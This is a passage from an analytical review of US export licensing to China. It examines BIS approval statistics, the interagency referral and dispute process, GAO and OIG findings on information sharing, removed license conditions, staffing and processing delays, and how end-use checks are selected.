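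The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already answered part of this argument. When the committee published the figures for early 2022, BIS officials replied in *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) that approvals alone could not show whether a licensing policy was effective. Kendler repeated some of this reasoning in testimony five days after McCaul released the review. BIS published further data in July 2024 in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024).

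Much of the disagreement over percentages comes from applications that BIS returned without action. According to the South China Morning Post's *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early* (2023), the committee's figure of 8 percent denied represented 19 of 242 applications. BIS returned another 31 and approved 192, so the approval rate was 79 percent, not 92 percent.

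CSET calculated the approval rate for all China applications, except deemed exports, in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The rate was 92 or 93 percent excluding returned applications and 73 percent including them. The 73 percent figure is close to the rate in the OIG's data and to the fiscal 2022 rate that Reuters reporter David Shepardson took from BIS's written testimony.

| Source | Applications counted | Period | Approved |
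|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department OIG | China | Fiscal 2018–2022 | 74% (17,801 of 24,048) |
| CSET | China, without returned applications | Fiscal 2018–2022 | 92–93% |
| CSET | China, with returned applications | Fiscal 2018–2022 | 73% |
| Shepardson | China | Fiscal 2022 | 69.9% |
| Kendler | China | Calendar 2022 | About 74% (of 5,064) |
| House Foreign Affairs Committee | China, items on the Commerce Control List | 2021 | Nearly 90% |
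| South China Morning Post | Chinese parties on the Entity List | January–March 2022 | 79% (192 of 242) |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Chinese parties on the Entity List | 2018–2023 | 67% (2,641 of 3,934) |

Some exporters correct a returned application and then get a license, so counting every return as a refusal makes BIS look stricter than it was. Others give up, and leaving their applications out makes BIS look more lenient than it was. The share of proposed sales that eventually got a license must therefore lie between CSET's two figures, but BIS's published totals do not show how many exporters gave up.

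A better percentage would still measure strictness poorly, because exporters choose what to apply for. Wolf explained that companies rarely spend money on an application they expect to be denied, so the statistics include very few sales with an obvious military purpose. Kendler made the same point, adding that applications for China fell 26.2 percent from 2021 to 2022. This self-selection weakens the committee's inference that high approval rates mean officials are lax, and it also means BIS cannot use a 26 percent rate of denials and returns as proof of rigor.

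The dollar values are even harder to interpret. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officials said the values are exporters' estimates of what they might ship over a license's four-year life, and that exporters leave many licenses partly unused. After BIS extended its controls on Huawei to certain foreign-made goods in August 2020, the totals also included mass-market products that had never needed a license before. BIS's examples of approved items included office furniture, exercise equipment and touchpad sensors for tablets. Some applications covered goods that the listed company would never receive, such as test equipment for a supplier's factory.

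The committee's own report suggests how far the value of licenses can exceed the value of shipments. It valued licensed exports of controlled goods from the United States to China at $1.5 billion in 2021, while BIS counted $222 billion in approvals that year involving Chinese parties on the Entity List. The two totals cover different goods, since the larger one includes unlisted and foreign-made items, but the gap is a good reason not to read the $23 billion or the $60 billion as the value of technology delivered. BIS should apply the same caution to its own total of $545 billion in licenses denied, revoked or returned from 2018 to 2023, compared with $335 billion approved.

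Mondaq's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* breaks down the 113 approvals behind the committee's Huawei figure by type of item. Eighty were for items classed as EAR99, which the regulations cover but the Commerce Control List does not. Another 25 were for items controlled only for antiterrorism reasons. Neither kind typically needs a license for China unless the buyer is on a list like the Entity List. The other eight approvals were for more tightly controlled electronics and telecommunications items.

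The committee objected that EAR99 is a legal category, not a measure of military value, and noted that investigators had found many EAR99 components in Russian weapons. BIS also described the licenses from early 2022 as mainly for EAR99 and other items that raised no significant security concern, yet 115 of the 192 included controlled technology. BIS's description could still be accurate if most of that technology was only lightly controlled, as in the Huawei licenses. CSET points out that BIS does not publish its licensing data by item sensitivity, so outsiders can't check.

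### Whether a stricter policy would help

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and exporters also dispute the committee's remedy. BIS argued that blocking the export of something a Chinese company can buy elsewhere may achieve little and may weaken the American industry that national security depends on. Industry made a similar case in a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies doing business in China. In the survey, 82 percent of companies said their pending licenses covered items with comparable non-American alternatives. Companies waiting for licenses have an interest in saying so, and the published percentages are consistent with as few as 11 responses.

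The committee anticipated this objection, arguing that refusing licensed exports would cost little because they were only about 1 percent of American exports to China. That argument is reasonable for trade as a whole, but not for a company that depends on those sales. It also does not address foreign substitutes, though the committee did want allied governments to adopt matching controls. The choice depends largely on how often Chinese buyers divert licensed goods and how easily they could replace them, but the OIG did not measure either.

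The two reviews overlap on one question, whether BIS refers license applications to other agencies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said that BIS appeared not to be following its own regulation on consulting them, and recommended making referrals mandatory. The OIG found that officers had referred all the applications in its sample to the appropriate agencies. The OIG's evidence on whether referrals took place is stronger, because the committee relied on interviews with current and former officials. But committee staff were also concerned that BIS gave the other agencies' views little or no consideration, and a record of a referral does not show what BIS did with the advice.

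## Consulting the Defense, Energy and State Departments

GAO reported in June 2025 (GAO-25-107431) that the agencies reviewing applications referred by BIS lacked ready access to everything BIS knew about foreign buyers, and that BIS had removed license conditions that the agencies had already agreed on.

GAO relied on different evidence from the OIG's file review. It interviewed officials, obtained written answers from BIS and the three departments, read operating procedures from BIS and Defense, and compared the arrangements with federal standards for internal control. It did not report testing a sample of license files. The report is good evidence of how the agencies share information, but much weaker evidence of how often something goes wrong. It also covers licenses for all destinations, not only China.

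### From referral to recommendation

The process is based on Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995), which President Bill Clinton signed that December. The order gives BIS nine days from registering an application to check the classification, ask the exporter for missing information, and either decide the application or refer it.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the part of the EAR that carries out the order, Defense is concerned mainly with items controlled for national security and regional stability, and Energy with items controlled to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. State's interests are wider and include missile technology, crime control and sanctions.

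An agency has 10 days to tell BIS what further information it needs, and BIS must then request that information from the exporter. The agency has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, not counting the time the exporter takes to answer. An agency that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite a basis in both the statute and the regulations. If an agency sends no recommendation in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

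This last rule prevents an agency from blocking an export by ignoring it. It also puts time pressure on a reviewer who suspects that BIS holds relevant information about the buyer, because the order pauses the deadline for questions to the exporter but not for a search of the government's own files.

### When the agencies disagree

If the recommendations conflict, the application goes to the Operating Committee, the first of up to four stages of dispute resolution. Commerce chairs the first three. Representatives of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA's nonproliferation center are nonvoting members of the two committees.

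| Stage | Members | Who decides | Time limit | How a department appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State | The chair, in most cases | 14 days after recommendations are due | A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, writes within 5 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries or their deputies | Majority vote | 11 days | The head of the department writes within 5 days |
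| Export Administration Review Board | The secretaries of the four departments | Majority vote | 11 days | The head of the department writes to the President within 5 days |
| President | – | The President | None in the order | – |

With the nine days for initial processing and 30 for agency review, these limits add up to the order's overall limit of 90 days. A case can take longer because the clock stops for some steps, such as pre-license checks and required consultations with other governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's web page *Operating Committee (OC)* describes the 14 days as an average, but the regulation makes them a maximum.

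Few applications reach these committees. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed 37,943 applications in fiscal year 2023. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* counts 614 cases at the Operating Committee, about 1.6 percent of the total, and 45 of those, about 7 percent, went on to the Advisory Committee. BIS did not break the disputes down by destination, so the figures do not show how often the agencies disagreed about China. The main text of the *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives no count of disputes.

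The 2023 proportions are close to those in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, by Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to 2021. Kim wrote that about 1 percent of applications traditionally reached the committee, and that cases rarely reached the Review Board. But the committee's work on China had grown. After BIS put Huawei and SMIC on the Entity List and tightened its rules on military buyers, the agencies often disagreed about what the new rules meant. According to Kim, the rules did not make clear what officials should approve or deny.

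### One chair or four votes

The Operating Committee's chair is a Commerce civil servant who considers the other departments' recommendations but does not have to follow the majority. Even if Defense, Energy and State all recommend denial, the chair can approve the license unless one of them appeals.

President Clinton made exceptions in October 1996, when *Amendment to Executive Order 12981* (1996) required a majority vote on certain commercial communication satellites and on technology for the hottest parts of aircraft engines. A 2018 law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, also allows votes on "emerging or foundational technology". The same law gave the President 180 days to review the dispute process and report to Congress on whether it was consistent with national security objectives. In January 2019, President Trump delegated that job, to be done in coordination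 with other departments, to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department runs the process.

Kim defended the chair's authority. Kim argued that civil servants at this level should apply the existing regulations to agreed facts, much as a judge would, and that a department that dislikes the result should try to change the regulations. Letting the chair decide also prevents any one agency from dominating. Kim denied that chairs routinely ignored Defense, writing that most of the chair's decisions in recent years had matched unanimous recommendations from the agencies. However, Kim had run the process and published no figures to support this claim.

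The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 2023 review recommended majority voting, especially on exports to China. According to a law firm's summary, *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, the review cited a 60 percent increase in the Operating Committee's non-consensus decisions over fiscal years 2017 to 2019. This is compatible with Kim's claim that most decisions were unanimous if there were few non-consensus decisions to begin with.

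Members of Congress have tried to write the recommendation into law. In a House debate (Congressional Record, 2024), one bill's sponsor argued that it made "no sense for our Department of Defense to not have a vote" on what technology might reach the Chinese military. A later version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Export Dispute Resolution Act* (2026), would require majority votes on exports to countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China, and would let the chair decide without a majority if none formed.

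The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that bill 44–0 on April 22, 2026, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Rich McCormick of Georgia, offered the same text as an amendment to a larger bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

The bill would make a modest change. A majority of the four departments is three, so Defense would need the votes of both Energy and State to stop a license that Commerce favored. A two-two split would return the decision to the chair. The Advisory Committee already works in much the same way, since Kim wrote that a tied vote there leaves the Operating Committee chair's decision in place. The bill would mainly spare a department from having to get a senior official to sign an appeal within five days. That could matter because few disputes go beyond the Operating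 Committee.

One problem GAO identified is that some reviewers had not seen the relevant information about a buyer, and a vote would not help them.

### What reviewers can see

When an American company applies for a license to export an item to China, a BIS licensing officer handles the application in the unclassified Commerce USXPORTS Exporter Support System (CUESS). BIS then sends the application to the other agencies through USXPORTS, a classified Defense Department system, where their reviewers read it and enter recommendations. The reviewers do not normally use CUESS, although BIS has let them do so at times, such as during the pandemic and long USXPORTS outages.

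BIS may also have written a Bona Fides Information Report on the laboratory. These reports assess the risk that a foreign party will misuse an item or divert it to someone else, which is often the hardest part of judging an application. BIS keeps the reports on a classified SharePoint site instead of uploading them to USXPORTS. The site also holds other documents BIS has produced since 2016.

Officials at Defense and Energy told GAO that only a limited number of their staff could use the site, and that getting access for more people took time. Energy officials added that they did not always know when a report existed or someone had requested one, so they might not know to look.

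Searching the site for every buyer would be a poor use of a reviewer's time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its Information Triage Unit, which gathers information about foreign parties for the agencies, provided material relevant to 629 license applications in fiscal 2023. That was less than 2 percent of the applications BIS processed. The site may have relevant material for a larger share, since it also holds older reports, but many searches would probably still find nothing. A note in USXPORTS that a report exists would help a good deal, even if the reviewer then had to ask for access.

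When the agencies disagree about an application, BIS sends them relevant information by classified email before they meet to discuss it. Some reviewing officials told GAO that they had at times recommended denying an application to start a dispute, because they could not easily get this information otherwise.

To obtain a file this way, a reviewer has to give legal grounds for a denial they may not want. Senior staff have to spend time on a disagreement that may not exist, while the exporter waits for a decision. Agency officials told GAO that the tactic could waste resources and lengthen processing.

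The tactic also makes the figures on disputes harder to interpret. Some of the 614 cases in fiscal 2023 may have been requests for information rather than real disagreements, which could be one reason so many cases ended in unanimous recommendations, as Kim reported. GAO did not count how often reviewers used the tactic, so nobody can correct the figures for it.

BIS officials acknowledged that no single system held all the information reviewers said they needed. Defense officials said the original plan was for USXPORTS to be the official licensing database for every agency, but BIS uses it only for referrals and keeps CUESS as its main system. BIS suggested changing CUESS so that it could send documents to USXPORTS, and creating a portal for classified information that all reviewers could use. It said adding functions to USXPORTS would be up to Defense.

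The portal matters more for the reports on foreign parties because CUESS is unclassified, so a better link between CUESS and USXPORTS would not carry secret reports. For fiscal year 2025, BIS requested $3.5 million to begin modernizing its information technology more broadly, but Congress held BIS's funding at the 2024 level for the rest of that year.

GAO measured BIS against a general standard that agencies should give outside parties the information they need to help the agencies meet their objectives. It also cited a policy statement in the 2018 export control law that calls for "seamless access to and sharing of export control information" among the relevant agencies. The 1995 order supports GAO's position more directly because it requires BIS to refer an application together with "pertinent information". A BIS report on the buyer's reliability would seem to qualify, although the order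 does not mention such reports.

GAO said that recommendations made without full information might miss important concerns. That is a reasonable inference, but GAO cited no license that BIS would have refused if a reviewer had seen a particular report, and the size of the risk is unknown.

### Conditions that disappeared

A reviewing agency that has doubts about an export can ask for license conditions instead of recommending denial. According to GAO, agencies tend to add conditions on sending certain technologies to China, or to countries that make aircraft components for China.

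Officials from all three departments told GAO that BIS had not consulted them before removing conditions they had recommended. Defense identified seven licenses and said BIS had removed from each one or more conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed to. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere.

BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven licenses. It said the conditions on three of them repeated assurances the exporter had already given, and those on the other two concerned items or uses that were not part of the application or did not apply to the transaction. BIS said it had ultimately imposed conditions on the remaining two licenses. GAO did not report whether these were the conditions Defense wanted.

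BIS justified the five removals with a memorandum it had sent the reviewing agencies in November 2014. Conditions that restated rules elsewhere in the EAR had confused some exporters. BIS announced in the memorandum that every license would carry a standard introductory statement, and said reviewers would then need to add conditions only if they wanted something beyond what the EAR required.

BIS treated the memorandum as grounds for removing conditions that did not comply with it. Defense officials told GAO that the memorandum did not allow BIS to remove a condition without consulting the agency that had recommended it. They said BIS's leadership had agreed with them on this point, although GAO reported only Defense's account. They also called the memorandum outdated and confusing, and said it was unclear whether the reviewing agencies had ever agreed to its directives. State and Energy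 officials agreed that BIS's guidance on conditions had led to misinterpretation.

Defense's reading seems better, at least from GAO's description of the memorandum. Under it, reviewers need not write redundant conditions, but GAO mentioned no passage that allows BIS to delete conditions an interagency committee has already accepted.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a better argument that the removals made little practical difference. Under its regulations, a license covers only the items, uses and parties described in the application and any letters of explanation, and a license obtained with a false statement is void. If an exporter has applied to sell a sensor for factory automation, a condition against using it in missiles adds little, because the license does not authorize that use.

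But a condition can do more than an assurance in the application. The exporter must notify the parties in writing of each condition that applies to them, and the license may also require their written acknowledgment. A buyer who has signed an acknowledgment will find it harder to claim ignorance later. A condition also gives the officer who visits the buyer a specific restriction to check. GAO did not publish the wording of the conditions BIS deleted, so it is unclear whether the deletions gave up any of these benefits.

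The timing of the removals is harder to defend, because a department has five days to appeal an Operating Committee decision. If Defense accepts a license because the committee has agreed to limit who can see a technology, and BIS later removes that condition, Defense has given up its appeal for a protection it no longer has. Defense officials said they learned of the removals only when they looked up old licenses as precedents for new applications.

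Seven licenses are too few to show how common the practice was. Defense chose them to support a complaint, and GAO did not report how many licenses with agreed conditions Defense had searched, or when BIS issued the seven. Defense came across them while looking for something else, so it could easily have missed others. If it had found every case, the practice would be rare, since the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases in fiscal 2023 alone. State and Energy described the same practice, which makes it less likely that only Defense had the problem, but GAO reported no count of cases from either department.

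GAO could have measured the problem by comparing the conditions agreed in a random sample of Operating Committee decisions with those on the licenses BIS issued. The OIG's audit of 76 approvals did not make this comparison either. A license could pass the audit's referral test even if BIS had later deleted a condition that a reviewing agency had requested.

BIS told GAO that it had agreed in 2023 to stop removing conditions that were inconsistent with the memorandum and to send such cases to the other agencies for discussion and dispute resolution instead. GAO doubted this would be enough, because in the seven cases Defense cited, BIS had removed the conditions after the dispute process ended. Sending more cases through that process would not prevent later removals, and it would take more staff time and, according to BIS, lengthen processing. GAO did not report testing whether BIS had kept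 to the agreement.

### Recommendations without a response

Three of the report's four recommendations concern the reviewing agencies. The other asks for a long-term workforce plan. GAO numbered the three as follows:

- Recommendation 2: BIS should work with Defense, Energy and State to give them access to all relevant information on each application.
- Recommendation 3: BIS should consult the reviewing agencies before changing conditions that any of them recommended.
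- Recommendation 4: BIS should clarify its written guidance on conditions and reach agreement on it with the three departments.

The third goes further than BIS's 2023 promise because it covers any change to a recommended condition, including one made after a dispute has ended. The fourth would settle the argument over the 2014 memorandum.

Commerce agreed with all four recommendations by email before GAO published the report. The other three departments had no comments. In December 2025, however, Commerce told GAO that it did not plan to respond further to the recommendations. In April 2026, GAO still listed all four as open on the report's web page, where it said it considered them valid and would keep following up.

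Commerce may have made some of the changes without telling GAO, but the page shows no sign of that. A lack of money could explain slow progress on shared computer systems, which would also need Defense's cooperation, but it is a poor explanation for inaction on the third recommendation. BIS could carry out that recommendation by contacting the agency concerned before changing a condition.

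## Staff, workload and processing time

In the remaining recommendation of its June 2025 report (GAO-25-107431), GAO asks BIS to work out how many people it needs. BIS's budget had doubled since 2013, but almost none of the new positions went to the part of BIS that reviews license applications. BIS could not show GAO how it had arrived at the staff numbers it requested from Congress.

### Budget and positions

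From fiscal 2013 to fiscal 2024, BIS's appropriation grew by about $97 million, or 104 percent (52 percent after inflation), according to GAO. About $58 million of the increase came in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS used it mainly to strengthen controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and to set up an office that protects American communications technology and its supply chain from foreign adversaries. That office's work, such as restricting Chinese and Russian components in internet-connected cars, is separate from export licensing.

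| Part of BIS | Positions, fiscal 2013 | Positions, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration (licensing and export rules) | 217 | 218 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 |
| Communications technology and supply chain office | – | 104 |
| Other management and policy staff | 15 | 16 |
| Total | 403 | 585 |

These are funded positions, including vacant ones. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 were vacant, 14 of them in Export Administration. BIS had also hired temporary staff with emergency money for Ukraine, but later moved nearly all of them into permanent positions that were already vacant.

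### Applications per position

BIS processed 24,782 license applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, an increase of 53 percent. Dividing by the positions in Export Administration gives a rough measure of the load:

- 2013: 24,782 ÷ 217 ≈ 114 applications per position
- 2023: 37,943 ÷ 218 ≈ 174 applications per position

The second ratio uses data from different years, because the 218 positions are for fiscal 2024. Export Administration staff also write regulations and work with other governments, so the number of applications per licensing officer was higher than either ratio.

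Requests for BIS to classify a product fell from 5,577 to 3,700, and reviews of which agency controls an item fell from 1,203 to 191. The combined total of these, license applications, and rulings on whether a sale needs a license still rose by 34 percent. The mix of applications also changed in March 2020, when BIS took over licensing of certain firearms and related items from the State Department. The total counts each application equally, whether it is to sell rifle scopes to an ally or chipmaking equipment in Shanghai.

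### Why GAO wanted a different measure

BIS gave GAO these counts as its measures of workload. GAO accepted them as evidence of change over time but not as a basis for planning, because they do not show how long a task takes or how many people it requires. If a firearms application took two hours of staff time and a chip application took 20, a thousand more of either would raise BIS's count by the same amount, but the firearms applications would require about one extra employee and the chip applications about ten.

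BIS had once collected this kind of information, in a 2016 assessment of what staff did, how often and for how long. The assessment also recommended investments for fiscal years 2018 to 2022, but GAO found no mention of it in the budget requests for those years. BIS officials could not confirm whether anyone had used it after fiscal 2017, because the employees associated with it had left.

Another Commerce Department assessment, produced in March 2024, identified a need for more enforcement and technical experts. BIS told GAO that the proposed numbers came from a staffing model that analyzed current workload and forecast demand. GAO asked for the underlying analysis, but the material it received did not include the model. BIS also described the numbers as highly preliminary, so GAO did not publish them.

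BIS officials said that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from forecasting beyond the next annual request, and that legal spending limits often made them ask for much less than they might have. Even with these constraints, a plan could show Congress what work BIS would have to delay at different funding levels.

GAO found that BIS could not establish how many licensing staff it needed, but did not find that it had too few. In Recommendation 1, GAO therefore called for a long-term workforce plan, which under federal personnel guidance generally covers two to three years. GAO lists this recommendation and the other three as open.

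### Departures since 2024

BIS has since lost staff. Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), which also ran as Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, reports 19 percent turnover. The figure is actually a fall in headcount. According to the Office of Personnel Management, BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024. That is 19 percent of the 533 employees in GAO's data (585 positions less 52 vacancies). Turnover may have been higher, because a fall in headcount doesn't include employees who left and were replaced.

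Bloomberg estimated from LinkedIn profiles, BIS's website and interviews that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left. This is weaker evidence than the personnel data. Some of Bloomberg's sources said at least 15 licensing officers had left, and the director responsible for semiconductor licensing also left. Ten of the 12 most senior jobs in Export Administration had changed hands since the start of 2025. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked.

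In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren linked the delays at BIS to a loss of roughly 20 percent of staff across the whole Commerce Department. She also asked how many people had left BIS itself since January 20, 2025, and how many BIS had replaced.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received a 23 percent budget increase for fiscal 2026, but Transport Topics reports that most of the new money is for enforcement jobs. At a House hearing in July 2026, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended a request for another $215 million, according to Legis1. More enforcement staff may catch more illegal shipments but will do little to shorten the wait for a license. A November 2026 BIS rule added to the licensing workload by requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,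 with an exemption for some American-owned companies.

### Processing times in 2025 and 2026

BIS began pausing many license reviews around February 5, 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). Bloomberg found that the pause was still in effect in March. By August, thousands of applications were stalled, according to two sources cited in Maritime Professional's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export* repeated the claim that the backlog was the worst in more than 30 years.

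The Bureau of Industry and Security's own averages are less dramatic. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025.

| Period | Applications processed | Average processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 days |
| Calendar 2024 | Not given | 60 days |
| Calendar 2025 | About 30,500 | 62 days |

BIS pointed out that 62 days was well below the 90-day limit, despite a 43-day government shutdown. Warren's letter compared the 62 days with 38 days in 2023, but did not mention the 60-day average for 2024. If that average is right, almost all of the increase came before the pause and the departures of 2025, so neither can be its main cause, though they may help explain why processing did not speed up again. Outsiders have little to check the 2024 figure against, because BIS had apparently not published its fiscal 2024 report by July 2026,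 when Warren asked for it.

The official average also leaves out applications that are still waiting. If BIS decides nine applications in 40 days each and holds a tenth application for 300 days, the average stays at 40 days until BIS decides the tenth. A large backlog can therefore build up without raising the average.

The Semiconductor Industry Association compiled Bloomberg's 76-day average only from members' licenses to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom in the first half of 2025. The average does not cover exports to China or BIS's work as a whole, and the period includes the pause. The person familiar with BIS's operations said that chips going to allied countries need a license only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a U.S. blacklist. If that is correct, the licenses in the average were not for routine sales.

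The causes of the fall in applications processed are hard to separate. The same person blamed the shutdown and a 15 percent drop in applications from 2024 to 2025. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, links slower processing to the shutdown and staff turnover.

### What exporters report

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed American technology exporters between January and March 2026. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56 percent of respondents said reviews took more than 180 days on average, and only 22 percent reported averages within the 90-day limit. More than half said they had lost business because of delays.

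The survey had only 31 substantive responses. The percentages on review times appear to be based on 27 answers, so the 56 percent would represent 15 companies. Three industry associations distributed the survey, about two-thirds of respondents were in the semiconductor industry, and nearly all were large companies. CSIS warned that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and that it could not verify the responses.

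These results can be consistent with BIS's 62-day average. BIS averages across applications from every industry, while the survey counts each company once, however many applications it filed. A chip company with a few difficult applications for China could report 200 days in a year when BIS approved thousands of simpler exports within weeks.

Companies that named China as a primary market reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others. The first group had 20 companies and the second had seven, and CSIS did not ask for separate times for applications to China, so the gap is only weak evidence that those applications took longer. Several respondents said that BIS appeared to hold applications for China at the final approval stage while staff waited for policy guidance from the bureau's leaders.

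In the July 2026 US-China Business Council survey mentioned earlier, two-thirds of companies reported licenses pending for at least three months, and 31 percent reported licenses pending for one to two years (Zheng 2026, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*). Most said comparable licenses had taken one to three months before the current administration. This survey also had 31 respondents, and some companies may have answered both surveys. Together, the surveys are good evidence that some exporters face very long waits, but they cannot show how many of BIS's applications are affected.

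### Whether slower review improves security

Much of the dispute concerns Kessler's personal role. Transport Topics reports that BIS handles more than a hundred licenses a day and that Kessler's predecessors rarely weighed in on individual ones, while Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly all of them. In NPR's *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), one current and two former employees said that fear of a wrong decision had led Kessler to screen every application, creating a bottleneck. Kate Koren, a co-author of the CSIS survey who left BIS in January 2026, told NPR that the leadership was "unsure of the direction". The person familiar with BIS's operations acknowledged tighter control but denied that it had caused a backlog.

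The White House defended closer review by saying that officials had previously rubber-stamped decisions with serious security implications. There is a reasonable case for caution, since BIS cannot recall a chip once a Chinese buyer has it, and the reviewing agencies have sometimes lacked ready access to information about buyers that more time could let them find. CSIS also accepts that sensitive exports to countries of concern need rigorous review.

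BIS's main evidence is that it granted 16 new licenses involving companies on the Entity List in the last nine months of 2025, compared with more than 2,100 under the Biden administration. That is about 21 a year, compared with 525. The drop shows that BIS became stricter toward these companies, but it doesn't show that BIS needed more time, because officials can refuse an application quickly if the policy is to refuse it.

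The security value of a delay depends on what officials do with the time. Visits to buyers account for little of the delay, since BIS completed only 54 of these pre-license checks worldwide in fiscal 2025. Exporters report that applications wait for policy guidance after the experts have finished. If so, the delay blocks the sale but may add no new information about the buyer. It also has the effect of a refusal, but gives the exporter no decision to appeal.

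The U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in April, would produce better evidence on processing times. It would require BIS to give Congress quarterly figures on average and median times by country and type of item, and on applications pending for 90 days or more. The bill also says BIS should decide applications within 90 days and would require it to explain any delay to the applicant after 120. In House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog in Export License*, Democratic sponsor Gregory Meeks blames the backlog for significant harm to industry, while Republican sponsor Darrell Issa praises BIS's efforts to reduce regulatory burdens.

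The bill would also require GAO to audit whether BIS makes licensing decisions on time and to identify bottlenecks. As written, it would not require GAO to examine whether longer reviews led to better decisions. GAO could test this by sampling delayed applications and checking whether officials learned anything during the wait that changed the outcome.

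## Choosing which shipments to check

In audits published in March 2020 and May 2026, the OIG examined how BIS's export compliance specialists choose shipments for end-use checks. Both times, it found that BIS could not show that the checks followed its own priorities.

The May 2026 audit covered goods that might reach Russia and Belarus, but the Commerce Department OIG also relied on it in its June 2026 audit of China for how checks are selected. The specialists who choose checks for China probably belong to the same small team. BIS's international operations division had seven specialists at the time of the 2020 audit, and eight specialists selected the Russia-related checks.

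BIS has a policy of denying licenses for sensitive exports to Russia, so the specialists mostly looked for goods that might be shipped there through a third country. For China, they can also start from the thousands of licenses that BIS has approved.

### How specialists find candidates

BIS issues annual targeting guidelines that prioritize dual-use items, emerging technologies and shipments to regions of strategic concern. The guidelines cover exports both with and without a license.

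A specialist finds candidates for pre-license checks by looking through pending applications in BIS's licensing system. For post-shipment verifications, the specialist searches past licenses and shipping records. Exporters file the shipping records electronically, listing the item, the parties and the legal basis for the export. Customs and Border Protection runs the filing system, and BIS specialists can search the records in that agency's targeting system.

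A specialist might filter the records for one type of test equipment and notice that a small trading company in Hong Kong has bought far more of it than its business would explain. BIS then asks the exporter or freight forwarder for documents and generally arranges a visit only if the documents do not resolve the concern. The reviewing agencies can also request checks, and other BIS offices suggest companies based on intelligence.

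### The 2020 audit

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020) covers checks from fiscal years 2015 to 2017. The auditors interviewed six of the seven specialists and found that each had developed their own method, in most cases over many years. The specialists differed over whether to search licensed or unlicensed exports and which classification numbers to look for. One searched back a month and another three years.

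The OIG accepted that some variation in how specialists selected checks was reasonable because they covered different regions. But BIS had no written procedure for selecting checks, so a specialist's method would be lost when that person left.

The auditors also tested whether the reasons specialists recorded for their choices matched BIS's targeting criteria. They took five criteria that they could identify from a check's record, such as the country or classification number, and looked at whether specialists had selected the corresponding reason from a menu in IMS-R for checks that met each one. The recorded reason matched the criterion no more than 66 percent of the time. Some specialists had chosen vague reasons such as "compliance", and the menu did not fully match BIS's criteria.

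This result means that BIS could not use its records to tell whether specialists were following the guidelines. It does not mean that a third of the checks were badly chosen, because the auditors had picked only checks that met at least one of the criteria for the test. The records also showed the same opening and closing date for 1,440 of 3,106 completed checks, which made it hard to tell which year's guidelines had applied.

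### What the specialists had missed

In the same audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General compared shipping records for unlicensed exports with BIS's public lists of restricted parties, by name and country, and found more than 1,300 possible matches. BIS specialists did not routinely make this comparison.

BIS reviewed 40 of these matches. In 39 cases the address differed from the one on the list, and BIS took no further action. The remaining one was a possible violation that BIS already knew about. This suggests that most of the matches were false alarms, but a restricted company can trade from a second address, and the OIG did not report how BIS chose the 40. BIS said that full screening was not feasible with its resources and that it would need help from Customs and Border Protection.

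Another search concerned a license exception for exports to 44 countries that BIS considers relatively low-risk. The filing system is supposed to reject the exception for any other destination, but a fault let some filings through between September 2017 and February 2018. The auditors found nine exports to ineligible countries and another 46 that were going to eligible countries but involved a recipient or intermediary tied to an ineligible one.

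Most of these 55 exports turned out to be lawful, mislabeled or already under investigation, but BIS opened six new investigative leads because of the OIG's work. The OIG did not name the ineligible countries, so the leads may not have involved China. They still show that a fairly simple search could find suspicious shipments that BIS had missed.

### The 2026 audit

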